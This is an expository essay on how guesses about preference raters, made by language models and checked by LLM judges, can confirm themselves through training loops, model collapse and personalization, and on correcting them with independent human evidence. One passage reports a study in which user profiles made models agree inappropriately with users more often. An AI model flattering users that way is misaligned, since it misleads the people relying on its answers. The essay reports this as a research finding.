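A sample of human verdicts can provide a check that doesn't depend on the LLM judge, as long as the people in the sample can know the answer. If the judge agrees with them on 200 guesses, it should be safe to use on the other 20,000. For example, readers can say whether a response sounds polite to them, so a judge that predicts their verdicts has learned what the developer wanted to measure. But readers who see only a preference pair can't know whether the person who rated it was in a hurry, so agreement with them doesn't show that the judge is right.

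Suppose a model writes guesses about 100 raters. Readers find 90 of them plausible, and an LLM judge approves the same 90, so it agrees with the readers perfectly. The developer then asks the raters and learns that 45 of the guesses are true, including 42 of those the judge approved. So 47% of the approved guesses are true, compared with 45% of all the guesses. The judge predicts which guesses readers find plausible, but its approval is almost no help in finding out which are true.

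| Human answers used to test the judge | What the judge's agreement supports |
|---|---|
| Readers' verdicts after seeing the judge's | Very little, because the judge influenced them |
| Readers' independent verdicts | The guess is plausible to readers |
| The same rater's later choices | The guess helps predict this rater |
| The rater's own account | The guess is true, as far as the rater knows and is willing to say |

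Plausible guesses will do for creating imaginary users to train on, but not for reversing a real rater's choice.

Even the raters' own accounts can validate a judge only if the sample includes enough false guesses and resembles the data on which the developer will use the judge. If 95% of the guesses are true, a judge that approves everything will agree with the raters 95% of the time. A judge that does well on guesses about hurried raters may still approve every false guess about second-language readers, and the developer won't find out if the sample contains no such guesses.

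## What happens when later models are trained on earlier guesses

A guess about a rater that passes the developer's check can go into the training data, and the model trained on those data may write the next batch of guesses. Each round's guesses then serve as evidence for the next round, so self-confirmation can build up. How much it builds up depends mostly on what the developer keeps between rounds and on the model's assumptions about raters. A calculation with a single trait can show both effects.

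### One trait and four loops

Suppose 30% of raters have trait A, such as reading English as a second language. On pairs like the tenancy pair, 60% of raters with the trait and 40% of the others pick the short answer, so it gets 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 46% of the clicks. The developer has one click per rater and no record of who has the trait.

A model starts with an estimate p of how common the trait is. It applies Bayes' rule to each click to get that rater's probability of having the trait, and the average of these probabilities becomes the new estimate, p′. If the model assumes that people with the trait pick the short answer at rate a and others at rate b, then

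$$p' = 0.46\,\frac{a\,p}{a\,p+b(1-p)} + 0.54\,\frac{(1-a)\,p}{(1-a)\,p+(1-b)(1-p)}$$

The next model starts from p′. Unless the estimate is 0 or 1, it stops changing only when the assumptions reproduce the real clicks, that is, when ap + b(1 − p) = 0.46.

With the correct rates of 60% and 40%, that happens at 30%. Progress is slow because a single click is weak evidence. A model that starts at 50% gets to 49.2% after one round and needs about 80 rounds to reach 31%. But a model will eventually get to 30% from any starting point between 0% and 100%.

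Now suppose the model assumes a stereotype, in which 90% of people with the trait pick the short answer and only 10% of others do. Even if its estimate starts at the true 30%, it rises to 39% after one round and 43% after two, then settles at 45%. This happens even though the developer has kept every real rating and none is wrong. Collecting a million more ratings would only make the estimate settle more firmly at 45%.

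The labeled data will also seem to prove the stereotype. At 45%, the model gives everyone who picked the short answer an 88% probability of having the trait, and everyone who picked the long one an 8% probability. A developer who adds up these probabilities will calculate that people with the trait choose the short answer 90% of the time. The true figure is 60%, but it isn't in the data.

Collecting several clicks from each rater would at least reveal a problem. If the stereotype were right, a rater would make the same kind of choice on two similar pairs 82% of the time. The real figure is 52%, assuming only the trait links a rater's two choices.

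Giving each rater a single label causes a different error. Suppose the model has the correct rates and starts from the true 30%, but the training format records only the most likely label for each rater. Someone who picked the short answer has a 39% probability of having the trait, and someone who picked the long one has a 22% probability. Neither figure is over half, so nobody gets the label. The next model then starts from 0%, and no click can raise that estimate. With the stereotyped rates, the same format labels everyone who picked the short answer, 46% of raters, and nobody else.

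In the last loop, the developer discards the real ratings and has each model simulate new raters and clicks from its own estimate. A model that estimates that 50% of raters have the trait and uses the correct rates will generate short choices 50% of the time, which matches its estimate. A model that started at 10% or 70% would also generate data that matched its estimate. The estimate therefore changes only by chance, with no tendency to return to 30%. With 1,000 simulated raters per round, it typically moves by a few percentage points over ten rounds.

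| Ratings in each round | Assumed rates of short choices | What the model passes on | Share with trait A after many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 60% and 40% (correct) | Probabilities | 30% (correct) |
| Real | 90% and 10% | Probabilities | 45% |
| Real | 60% and 40%, starting from 30% | The likeliest label | 0% |
| Simulated | 60% and 40% | New raters and clicks | Wherever it started, plus random drift |

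Real ratings can correct a model's estimate of how common a trait is among raters, but only if the model interprets the ratings correctly. If the model has a stereotype about what the ratings mean, more ratings don't correct it, because the model uses the stereotype to interpret every rating.

### What keeping real data protects

The loop with simulated ratings is a small example of model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) describes two stages. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, it converges on a distribution that barely resembles the original data, often with much less variety.

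Collapse happens even if each model learns its training data perfectly, because any finite sample can miss something. Suppose one rater in 1,000 has an unusual need. A round of 1,000 simulated raters has a 37% chance of including nobody with that need, and once the need is missing from one round, it can't return. Shumailov and colleagues show that repeated training of this kind always ends with a single outcome, and that each outcome's chance of being the one left equals its original share. If 30% of simulated raters had trait A at the start, there would be a 30% chance that all of them end up with it and a 70% chance that none do.

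This result assumes that each model trains only on the output of the model just before it. Shumailov and colleagues relaxed that assumption in one experiment. They fine-tuned a small language model over several generations on text the previous generation had written to replace a set of Wikipedia articles. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly.

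Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, went further and tested keeping all the earlier data. They trained a series of language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Errors increased from round to round when each model's stories replaced the earlier ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to the old ones.

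They explain the difference with a simpler model that fits a straight-line relationship. If new data replace old data, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If data accumulate, the error added in round i is proportional to 1/i², so the total stays limited because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65.

Accumulation was less effective with pictures of faces. Errors still rose, though much more slowly than with replacement. The models kept major features such as gender but seemed to stop generating glasses and accessories. Models trained on earlier guesses about raters could similarly lose rare needs while keeping common ones.

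Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled and then leveled off. The team that ran it called this collapse, while another team cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

Schaeffer and colleagues expect models trained on a growing mixture of real and synthetic web data to lose some rare material, often at the expense of particular subgroups, but not to fail catastrophically. They also note that in a simple mathematical model, the time to total collapse is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its initial variety. For web text, collapse would take trillions of models. For 1,000 simulated raters and a trait that starts at 30%, it would take about 1,200 rounds. Total collapse is hardly a practical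 worry in either case, but rare needs could disappear much sooner.

Work from 2026 is more cautious about how much protection real data provide. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier research implied, and cites evidence that adding a small, fixed proportion is not enough. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. Part of the disagreement is again about how to define collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares a model with one trained on the same amount of natural data, which is a stricter test than whether errors grow without limit.

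*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. It examines whether labels generated by earlier models can cause a screening step to discard important variables before anyone fits the final model. Something similar could happen if a developer used guessed traits to decide which facts about raters to record.

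In most of this research, the original data contain what the model is supposed to learn, as when stories in the first dataset show what the stories are like. But a click on the short tenancy answer doesn't show whether the rater reads English as a second language. If the model assumes the stereotype, keeping all the clicks preserves the fact that 46% of raters picked the short answer but leaves the estimate at 45%. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' "real" stories were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which shows that accumulation protects whatever was in the first dataset, including mistakes and any guesses about raters.

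### Chains that return to what the model expected

In the loop with simulated ratings, each model inherited the previous model's estimate. A developer may instead start every round from the same pretrained model, with the same expectations about raters. Each round then reintroduces those expectations, so the share doesn't only drift at random.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analyzed this kind of chain, which researchers call iterated learning. They were interested in how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. Each learner sees data d from the previous learner, draws a hypothesis h in proportion to its probability given those data, and produces data for the next learner:

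$$h_t \sim p(h \mid d_{t-1}) \propto p(d_{t-1} \mid h)\,p(h), \qquad d_t \sim p(d \mid h_t)$$

In a long enough chain, the frequency of each hypothesis matches its probability under the learners' prior, p(h), regardless of the data that started the chain.

Suppose every model in a chain has a prior of 30% that a rater has trait A and uses the correct rates of 60% and 40%. One model guesses that a rater has the trait and simulates a click for that rater. The next model is given only that click, and it guesses that the rater has the trait 32% of the time, compared with 29% if the first guess had been that the rater didn't have it. A single step therefore removes nearly all the information the first guess contained about this rater. Over more steps the chain settles at the 30% prior, and it would settle just as reliably at 60% if the prior were 60% because of a stereotype.

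People behave this way too. In a 2007 experiment by Kalish and colleagues, participants formed chains in which each person learned a relationship between two quantities from the previous person's answers. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports that the chains converged on a rising straight line within four generations, whatever relationship they started from.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, ran such chains with GPT-4, without retraining it. In one task, they gave GPT-4 the results of ten coin flips, and it estimated the proportion of heads in another 100 flips of the same coin. They then generated ten new flips at that rate for the next round. They ran 100 chains of 12 rounds, starting from 30%, 50% or 70% heads. By the end, most estimates were close to 0% or 100%. If GPT-4's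 estimates about people leaned toward extremes in the same way, repetition alone could flatten a group split 60–40 over short answers into one described as almost unanimous.

The theorem requires each learner to draw its hypothesis at random according to the probabilities. A model that always picks the most likely hypothesis would never guess trait A in the example above, so the chain would end at 0% instead of 30%. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) returns to the task of estimating proportions and proposes a way to tell whether a language model draws hypotheses at random or always picks the most likely one.

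Guo and colleagues tested iterated learning with actual training. Two 7-billion-parameter models each wrote 50,000 passages per round for ten rounds, and each round the researchers fine-tuned the original model on the latest passages. Rare forms disappeared before common ones. But a measure of how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures rose to 0.47 over the first three rounds, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. A developer who stopped checking after three rounds would have seen only improvement on that measure.

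Filtering prevented this decline when it selected passages that were useful to a reader. The researchers had a larger model score each passage on question answering, consistency and summarization. Training on the highest-scoring 70% preserved the consistent structure, while training on a random 70% did not. A similar filter for guesses about raters would test whether each guess predicts choices that real people made.

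Guo and colleagues also cite a proof by Ren and colleagues that training a model repeatedly on its own output strengthens its prior biases in every round. The proof assumes that language models approximate Bayes' rule when they learn from examples in a prompt.

### When people choose what the next model learns from

In many systems, people select which of a model's outputs survive. The image generator Midjourney, for example, offers four pictures for each prompt, and one public dataset consists of the pictures that users asked to enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied what happens when each new model trains on such choices. If users choose from a very large number of outputs, the probability of output x changes from one round to the next according to

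$$p_{t+1}(x) \propto p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)}$$

where r(x) is the reward, or how much people like x. Average reward rises in every round, and variety falls until only the outputs with the highest reward remain. Ferbach and colleagues show that t rounds of this are equivalent to ordinary reward training in which the penalty for moving away from the original model has shrunk to 1/t.

The process is slower if users choose between only two outputs, but it ends the same way. Suppose a chatbot gives short and long answers equally often, and users pick the short one in 60% of choices between a short and a long answer. If each new model trains only on the chosen answers, the share s of short answers becomes s + 0.2s(1 − s) in the next round. It rises from 50% to 55%, then to 60%, and reaches 89% after ten rounds. The users' preferences haven't changed, and they would still pick the long answer in 40% of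 choices between a short and a long one.

Selection can also favor some groups without anyone intending it. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image model on ten kinds of object and had it generate 50,000 images per round. They kept 2,500, favoring those that a classifier had labeled most confidently. They didn't select by kind of object, but the classifier was more confident about some kinds than others, so the shares of the ten kinds grew increasingly unequal. When two-thirds of the training mixture was real images, the shares stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose.

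A developer who keeps only the guesses about raters that an LLM judge scores most confidently would be using a similar filter. Guesses about familiar types of people could displace the rest, even if the filter had no explicit rule about types.

Selection amplifies the tastes of particular people. Ferbach and colleagues describe a dataset of AI-generated images. Its documentation warns that its curators lacked diversity and were mostly from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. Developers fitted a reward model to the curators' ratings and used it to select synthetic images for LAION-Aesthetics, another image dataset. The tastes of one narrow group can therefore influence models trained much later, although Ferbach and colleagues don't measure by how much.

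It is less clear whether models also pick up traits unrelated to what the raters were judging. In a small test, researchers trained four copies of a half-billion-parameter model, each on about 600 PRISM preference pairs from neutral conversations, with raters from a different country for each copy. The American and British copies differed slightly in formatting, such as how many colons they used, but none of the four reliably moved closer to its raters' national opinions on other subjects. With so little data and such a small model, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

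A written hypothesis about a rater can reach the next model more directly, because the hypothesized trait appears in the text of the training example even if the rater's choices didn't reflect it.

### How tailored answers limit what a rater can reveal

A feedback loop can seem to confirm a false guess even if every choice the user makes is genuine. Suppose the tenancy rater is a returning user, and the chatbot stores the guess that they are short of time. The next time it asks them to compare two answers, both are short. Someone who would have preferred a full page in plain words still has to pick a short answer, so the choice is no evidence about whether this user is in a hurry.

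A later model may treat a user's choice of a short answer as evidence that the user is in a hurry, even if the user was offered only short answers. Suppose the model starts with a 30% probability that the user is in a hurry, and assumes that people in a hurry choose short answers 60% of the time and other people do so 40% of the time. Each short choice then multiplies the odds by 1.5, and ten of them raise the probability to 96%.

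A preference pair includes both answers, so a model that reads the whole record could detect this mistake. A profile reduced to "always picks short answers" no longer contains those answers. Even the full record doesn't show what the user would have chosen from a wider range. Conversation can reveal more than clicks because a dissatisfied user can ask for the missing steps, but only if they know something is missing.

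Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add the possibility that the answers change the user. In their theory, users choose among a model's outputs, the next model trains on the chosen ones, and users' preferences w then move towards the average features φ̄ of what the new model produces:

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\beta)\,w_t + \beta\,\bar{\varphi}(p_{t+1})$$

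Here β is how quickly users adapt. If training uses only the chosen outputs, any output can become the only one left if it starts with a large enough share and users already lean far enough towards it. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". The winner need not be the output users would have liked best at the start.

Adding a fixed set of reference data in each round can prevent this. If the reference share is large enough, the system always reaches the same outcome, wherever it started. The mathematical guarantee depends on an upper bound on how much each round can magnify a small difference between two models. At a moderate setting for how consistently users pick what they prefer, that bound is about 139, so the guarantee would cover only mixtures with less than 1% synthetic data. Mixtures with more synthetic data may also be stable, but the bound doesn't prove it.

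If preferences adapt as Wei and colleagues assume, a guess can become true after the chatbot acts on it. A user who once wanted full explanations may come to prefer short answers after months of getting them. A developer who then asks this user what they prefer will hear that they like short answers and conclude that the original guess was right. The user may be happy, but their answer no longer shows what they wanted when the chatbot made the guess.

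### Loops between a model and many users

None of these experiments trained a model on an earlier model's guesses about raters. They used stories, encyclopedia articles, images and coin flips, so they show how such errors could grow but not how fast. Real conversations provide some evidence of the wider loop between chatbots and their users.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chatbots learn people's beliefs, strengthen them by repeating them back, and then learn the strengthened versions, until a population settles on beliefs that may be false. In the paper's mathematical model, people and an AI system estimate an unknown number. The system combines everyone's estimates and announces the result. People treat the result as independent evidence, but it is partly based on their own estimates, so they count their own evidence twice.

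If N − 1 people use the system, it gives each person's estimate a weight of λ₁, and each person gives its announcement a weight of λ₂, then the group fails to reach the truth when

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

A weight of 1 means trusting the other party's estimate as much as one's own. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause lock-in, even though everyone keeps receiving accurate new measurements.

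Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model. Each copy held an opinion on a topic from a Reddit debate forum and repeatedly consulted another copy, which summarized everyone's opinions. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one end of the scale. This may partly reflect the tendencies of GPT-4.1 Nano, which was used for every role.

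For evidence from real use, Qiu and colleagues analyzed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over a year. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three model updates. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary because other changes over the same period could have affected what people wrote about.

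They also argue that personalization would shrink the echo chamber to one per user rather than remove it. By their formula, lock-in is harder with a single user because λ₁λ₂ must be greater than 1, which means at least one side has to give the other's estimate more weight than its own. But a chatbot estimating a user's tastes has little evidence apart from that user's behavior, so it may reasonably give that behavior ten times the weight of everything else. In that case, the formula predicts lock-in if the user gives the chatbot's picture of them a weight of just over 0.1.

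## Tests and corrections that use independent human evidence

A loop between a model and its users can continue as long as every check on a guess comes from the model or from behavior the model has influenced. Independent evidence can break the loop, and the most obvious source of it is the rater.

### Asking raters for their reasons

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, SIGDIAL 2026) tested how much a rater's recorded reasons help a model predict that rater's judgments. Thirty-two professional annotators compared pairs of chatbot responses for helpfulness or harmlessness, and could choose either response or "neutral". They then watched a replay of their session and explained their judgments aloud. The researchers gave four models one to eight of an annotator's past judgments and had them predict that person's other judgments.

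With no information about the annotator, the models correctly predicted 45.2% of harmlessness judgments and 49.6% of helpfulness judgments. Adding the annotator's past judgments raised accuracy to 48.9% and 50.1%, and adding the spoken reasons for those judgments raised it to 50.5% and 53.7%. The setup that He and colleagues recommend, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight judgments and their reasons, reached 58.1% and 55.8%. Logs of clicks, scrolling and mouse movements cost nothing extra to collect, but adding them to the judgments made the predictions less accurate.

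Annotators took just under a minute to make a judgment and about five more minutes to explain it. The benefit was modest, since the models' predictions were on average not significantly better than always guessing the annotator's most frequent answer. On items where an annotator disagreed with the majority, the models were right 36% to 37% of the time, while random guessing would be right a third of the time. They did worst with annotators who often disagreed with others, who are the people a developer would most like to understand.

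Raters' explanations can reveal differences that their ratings don't show. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026), a study with only a few annotators, found that people who give the same label may explain it quite differently.

*PrivacyAlign* used annotators' written reasons for their preferences in training. Its 599 annotators compared messages that AI agents had written with access to private information, marked what each message leaked or left out, and explained their preference. During training, an LLM judge used these annotations to score new responses to the same prompt. For Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, this raised the share of responses that neither leaked private details nor omitted necessary ones from 19.1% to 32.6%. A reward model trained on only the preferences and leak labels raised it to 26.1%. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect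 of the written reasons. The judges that scored the final responses also used human annotations.

Most of these explanations are about the messages rather than the annotators, which is often enough. If the tenancy rater writes "the long answer gives the wrong deadline", the developer can check the deadline without guessing anything about the rater.

### When raters are wrong about their own reasons

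People can sincerely give a false account of why they chose something. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between AI responses and then justify their choices. Four times per person, the justification page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

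Participants couldn't see both responses while they wrote, so the experiment doesn't show that people are always wrong about their reasons. But Wu also describes an older experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and people cited differences that did not exist.

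The replays used by He and colleagues may have helped annotators remember, but the researchers warn that the explanations could still be partly rationalizations. A developer can reduce this problem by asking raters about facts. The tenancy rater knows whether English is their first language but may not know whether that affected their choice, so their account of the cause needs another test. Their answer about their first language is enough to expose a false guess about their group, which a circular check could never do.

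### Testing a description on other ratings

One way to test a description of a rater is to set aside some of the rater's choices, write the description from the rest, and have a model use it to predict the ones set aside. The model's accuracy means little until the developer compares it with the accuracy of simpler predictions.

| The description predicts no better than | Likely reason |
|---|---|
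| No information about the rater | It contains nothing the model can use |
| The rater's most frequent choice | It only restates a habit |
| The rater's demographics | It may be a group label in other words |
| The rater's past ratings | Summarizing them added nothing |
| Another rater's description | It would suit almost anyone |

Sorensen and colleagues made three of these comparisons for value profiles. Comparing against another rater's description is less common, but it catches statements that would fit almost anyone, like "prefers clear answers". Suppose a model predicts 60% of choices correctly with no description, 66% with the rater's own and 64% with a stranger's. Four of the six points gained come from information that would help predict anyone's choices, and only two from information about this rater. With 100 choices set aside for testing, two points are two choices, so the developer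 would need many more choices, pooled over many raters, before relying on the difference.

Swaps of this kind have given varied results. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator that was not shown the user's profile preferred the response written without it in 62.5% of comparisons. Showing the evaluator the profile lowered this to 54.8%. Replacing the profile with a scrambled one removed 57% of that shift, so the other 43% came from having any profile at all. For users who revealed little about themselves, having the correct profile explained only 34% of the effect.

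In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), the user's own profile made models inappropriately agree with the user 5 to 12 percentage points more often, depending on the kind of question. Another person's profile had no significant overall effect. A profile that matches the user can therefore have a real but harmful effect. He et al. found a useful effect of 3 to 4 points when they compared an annotator's own past judgments with somebody else's.

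Comparing a rater's description with a stranger's can also make a bad description look good. If the rater's own description lowers accuracy from 60% to 58% and a stranger's lowers it to 50%, the rater's own does better, but the developer should still drop it. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) guard against this in *Less Is Personal* when they select past records to put in a prompt. They compare each record with similar ones from other users, but give credit for the difference only if the whole selection performs better than an empty profile.

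The test needs little new data, but it needs several ratings linked to the same person, so it doesn't work for anonymous clicks. It guards well against circularity and catches stereotypes that predict badly. The choices set aside should include pairs for which rival descriptions predict different choices. They should also come from before the chatbot began tailoring its answers, because otherwise a guess may score well on results it helped to produce. For demographic labels, Wang and colleagues' regrouping test also checks whether a model is following the label instead of the person.

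### Correcting a total with 200 answers

In the loop with a stereotype, the model's estimate of the share of raters who read English as a second language settled at 45%, when the true share was 30%. A small survey can correct this error, even though further clicks could not, however many were collected.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many predictions with a few real answers. Let f be the model's guess about a rater, 1 for having the trait and 0 for not having it, and let Y be the rater's own answer. With guesses about N raters and answers from a separate random sample of n, the estimated share of raters with the trait is

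$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{X}_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(X_j)-Y_j\big)$$

The first term is the average guess, and the second is the average error among the people who answered. Suppose the model assigns the trait to 45% of 10,000 raters and to 45% of a random sample of 200, but only 30% of the sample say they have it. The corrected estimate is 45 − (45 − 30) = 30%. If the model had assigned the trait to 48% of the sample, the estimate would have been 45 − (48 − 30) = 27%, because the sample would seem to contain slightly too many people whom the model labels as having the trait.

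The 95% margin of error is

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

where the first variance is that of the errors and the second that of the guesses. The 200 answers alone would give a margin of 6.4 percentage points. Whether the guesses improve on that depends on how many of the raters who have the trait the model labels correctly.

| Raters with the trait whom the model labels correctly | Margin with the formula above | Margin after tuning |
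|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0 points | 4.4 points |
| 80% | 7.0 points | 5.7 points |
| 45% (no better than chance) | 9.4 points | 6.4 points |

In the middle row, the 10,000 guesses contribute only about 2% of the variance, so a million guesses would barely narrow the margin. The basic formula also does worse there than ignoring the model. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying every guess by the same constant between 0 and 1, chosen from the data. When the guesses are poor, the constant is near 0 and they have little effect on the estimate.

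Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tried this on three survey questions about diet, economics and politics, with 100 human answers for each. Simulated answers alone gave averages that were off by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. Tuned corrections reduced the error to 3% to 5%. But the gain in precision was at most 14%, and untuned corrections were usually less precise than the 100 human answers alone. When the number of human answers is fixed, Krsteski and colleagues recommend using most of them for the correction instead of for training the simulator.

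In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) tested 83 questions from two American surveys. Models trained on real answers improved the precision of estimated averages as much as adding 7% to 12% to the number of respondents would have, while language models helped less. With the 7% to 12% gain, 200 raters would give the precision of 214 to 224. The correction therefore saves few interviews, and the main reason to use it is to remove the model's bias.

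It also requires a random sample. If second-language readers are half as likely as others to answer the survey, they will make up about 18% of the respondents instead of 30%, and the corrected estimate will probably be too low. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) adjusts for such gaps by combining ratings from simulated people with reweighted human ratings. The estimate is valid if either the rating-prediction model or the reweighting model is good enough. But the method relies on recorded characteristics to explain who answers, so it can't help if hurried raters skip the survey and nobody has recorded who was in a hurry.

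### Right totals with wrong individuals

After the correction, the developer knows that about 3,000 of the 10,000 raters have the trait. The model's labels still assign the trait to 4,500, so at least 1,500 of those labels are wrong, but the developer can't tell from the calculation which ones.

A related method makes this limit easy to see. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, propose design-based supervised learning, which replaces each predicted label ĝ with a corrected value:

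$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{g}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i-\hat{g}_i)$$

R is 1 if the researcher obtained the true answer for that item and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability, known in advance, of choosing the item for checking. Suppose the developer draws the 200 raters from the 10,000, so π is 0.02, and uses the model's guess as the prediction. A sampled rater who doesn't have the trait but was labeled as having it gets a value of 1 + 50 × (0 − 1) = −49. That value makes no sense as a description of one person, but the values average 30% over all 10,000 raters.

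The method also corrects estimates of relationships, such as whether second-language readers prefer short answers. Even highly accurate labels need this correction. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, uncorrected labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

The survey can also correct the stereotype in the loop. About 60 of the 200 raters would have the trait, and about 36 of those would have picked the short answer. That rate of 60%, with a margin of error of about 12 points, rules out the 90% the model used. If the model uses the measured rates instead, its estimate of how many raters have the trait will move towards the true 30% in later rounds. Collecting 200 short survey responses therefore strongly protects group estimates against self-confirmation, but it doesn't make any persona safe to use as a fact about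 its rater.

### Making room for "unknown"

A developer can at least avoid recording more in the individual descriptions than the evidence supports. Keeping several weighted hypotheses helps, but the earlier calculation gave no probability to reasons nobody had listed. Adding "some other reason" to the list solves this only if the option is vague enough. Suppose it replaces carelessness, with a prior of 20%. If the model assumes such raters pick the short answer exactly half the time, ten short choices in a row reduce its probability to 0.2%, just as they did for carelessness.

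If the model instead treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely for these raters, the probability of ten short choices is 1/11, or about 9%, close to the 11% for hurried raters. The probabilities are then 52% for "short of time", 31% for "second-language reader" and 17% for "some other reason". If the format allows only one label and requires 80% confidence, the correct entry is "unknown".

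This takes almost no effort, but it reduces coverage because most single clicks would end up as "unknown". It also limits the damage from a stereotype without detecting it, because the probabilities still come from the model. If the developer keeps only confident guesses, the raters who keep a label will be those who best match the model's stored patterns for the group. A later model trained on them could then represent the group as more uniform than it is.

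### Whether leaving out protected attributes works

Telling a model not to mention race, religion or language background keeps those words out of a persona, but the same assumptions can reappear as needs or interests, as they did in the chatbot advice Kantharuban and colleagues studied. For example, removing "second-language reader" but keeping "has trouble with official documents" may change very little.

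Excluding demographics still helps protect privacy. In one of Wang and colleagues' surveys, four demographic fields singled out only 0.1% of respondents and eight earlier answers singled out 18%, but the fields and answers combined singled out 90%. Without the demographics, people are therefore much harder to identify, though still far from anonymous. Excluding demographics also reduces accuracy only slightly if the model already has several of the person's answers.

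To check whether proxies remain, a developer needs the attributes withheld from the model. Wang and colleagues separate these uses, so the researcher can compare groups by demographics without putting the demographics in the prompt. A developer could do the same with volunteers who state their first language. If the model assigns "has trouble with official documents" to second-language readers far more often than to native speakers who made the same choices, it is using something other than the choices. If it assigns the phrase equally often to both groups for the same choices, the phrase may describe a need that is more common in one group. Removing every phrase that correlates with a group would also remove "wants plain words", and some readers would lose help they need.

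### Letting raters correct their descriptions

Raters who can see the descriptions attached to their IDs can delete false ones, such as "reads English as a second language." This corrects individual descriptions more directly than any other safeguard, and it gives workers some control over what the company records. But a rater's approval is weaker evidence than a correction, because raters may accept a description that is wrong. Wu's participants accepted false records of choices they had made moments before. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that explanations written by language models can sway people's judgments of what is plausible.

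Asking raters for their own answers first can reduce this influence. PrivacyAlign's annotators had to submit their labels, preference and explanation before they saw an AI-generated comparison of the two responses. The comparison listed differences without judging them, and annotators could then revise their answers. A developer could similarly ask raters to describe themselves before showing them the model's description, and save both. A developer could also show each rater four descriptions and ask which is theirs. If raters pick the right one about a quarter of the time, the descriptions contain nothing that people recognize as their own.

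Asking raters to review guesses about themselves works badly when the guesses concern motive or effort. Hardly anyone will confirm that they were careless, and a paid worker may hesitate to dispute a record that belongs to the company. Better evidence for these guesses comes from gold questions, which have known answers, and from videos that a rater judged without playing. Rater review is also impossible for old anonymous data.

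### Keeping the original ratings

Developers can make corrections only if they save each rater's original choice and both responses, even when a method reverses or drops the rating for training. They should label each inferred field as inferred, with the model that wrote it, the date, its probability and the ratings it came from. Simulated choices need the same label because they otherwise look like real ones.

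Developers can then leave everything inferred out of later training, and testers can avoid counting a rating as confirmation of a guess that was based on it. If developers also recorded which answers the chatbot had already tailored, they could exclude choices that the guess had influenced. Keeping these records mostly requires storage and discipline.

The usual measures may not reveal errors in preference data. Wu trained reward models on preference pairs after randomly swapping some of the chosen and rejected labels. With 10% of the labels swapped, one model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. Yet swapping about 16% halved the average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected responses. A developer who reversed 10% of ratings because of guessed motives might therefore see nothing unusual. Wu also describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. People found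 the bug only by inspecting the data months after release, and correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

These labels protect against self-confirmation only if somebody uses them. They don't remove what a model has already learned from earlier guesses. Keeping the ratings doesn't correct a stereotype either, as the loop that settled at 45% showed.

### Using past ratings without a description

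A developer could also store no description of the rater and instead give the model the rater's past choices when needed. Sorensen and colleagues found that past choices usually predict new ones at least as well as a summary does. The choices also contain no unsupported claims about who the person is, and a better model can reinterpret them later.

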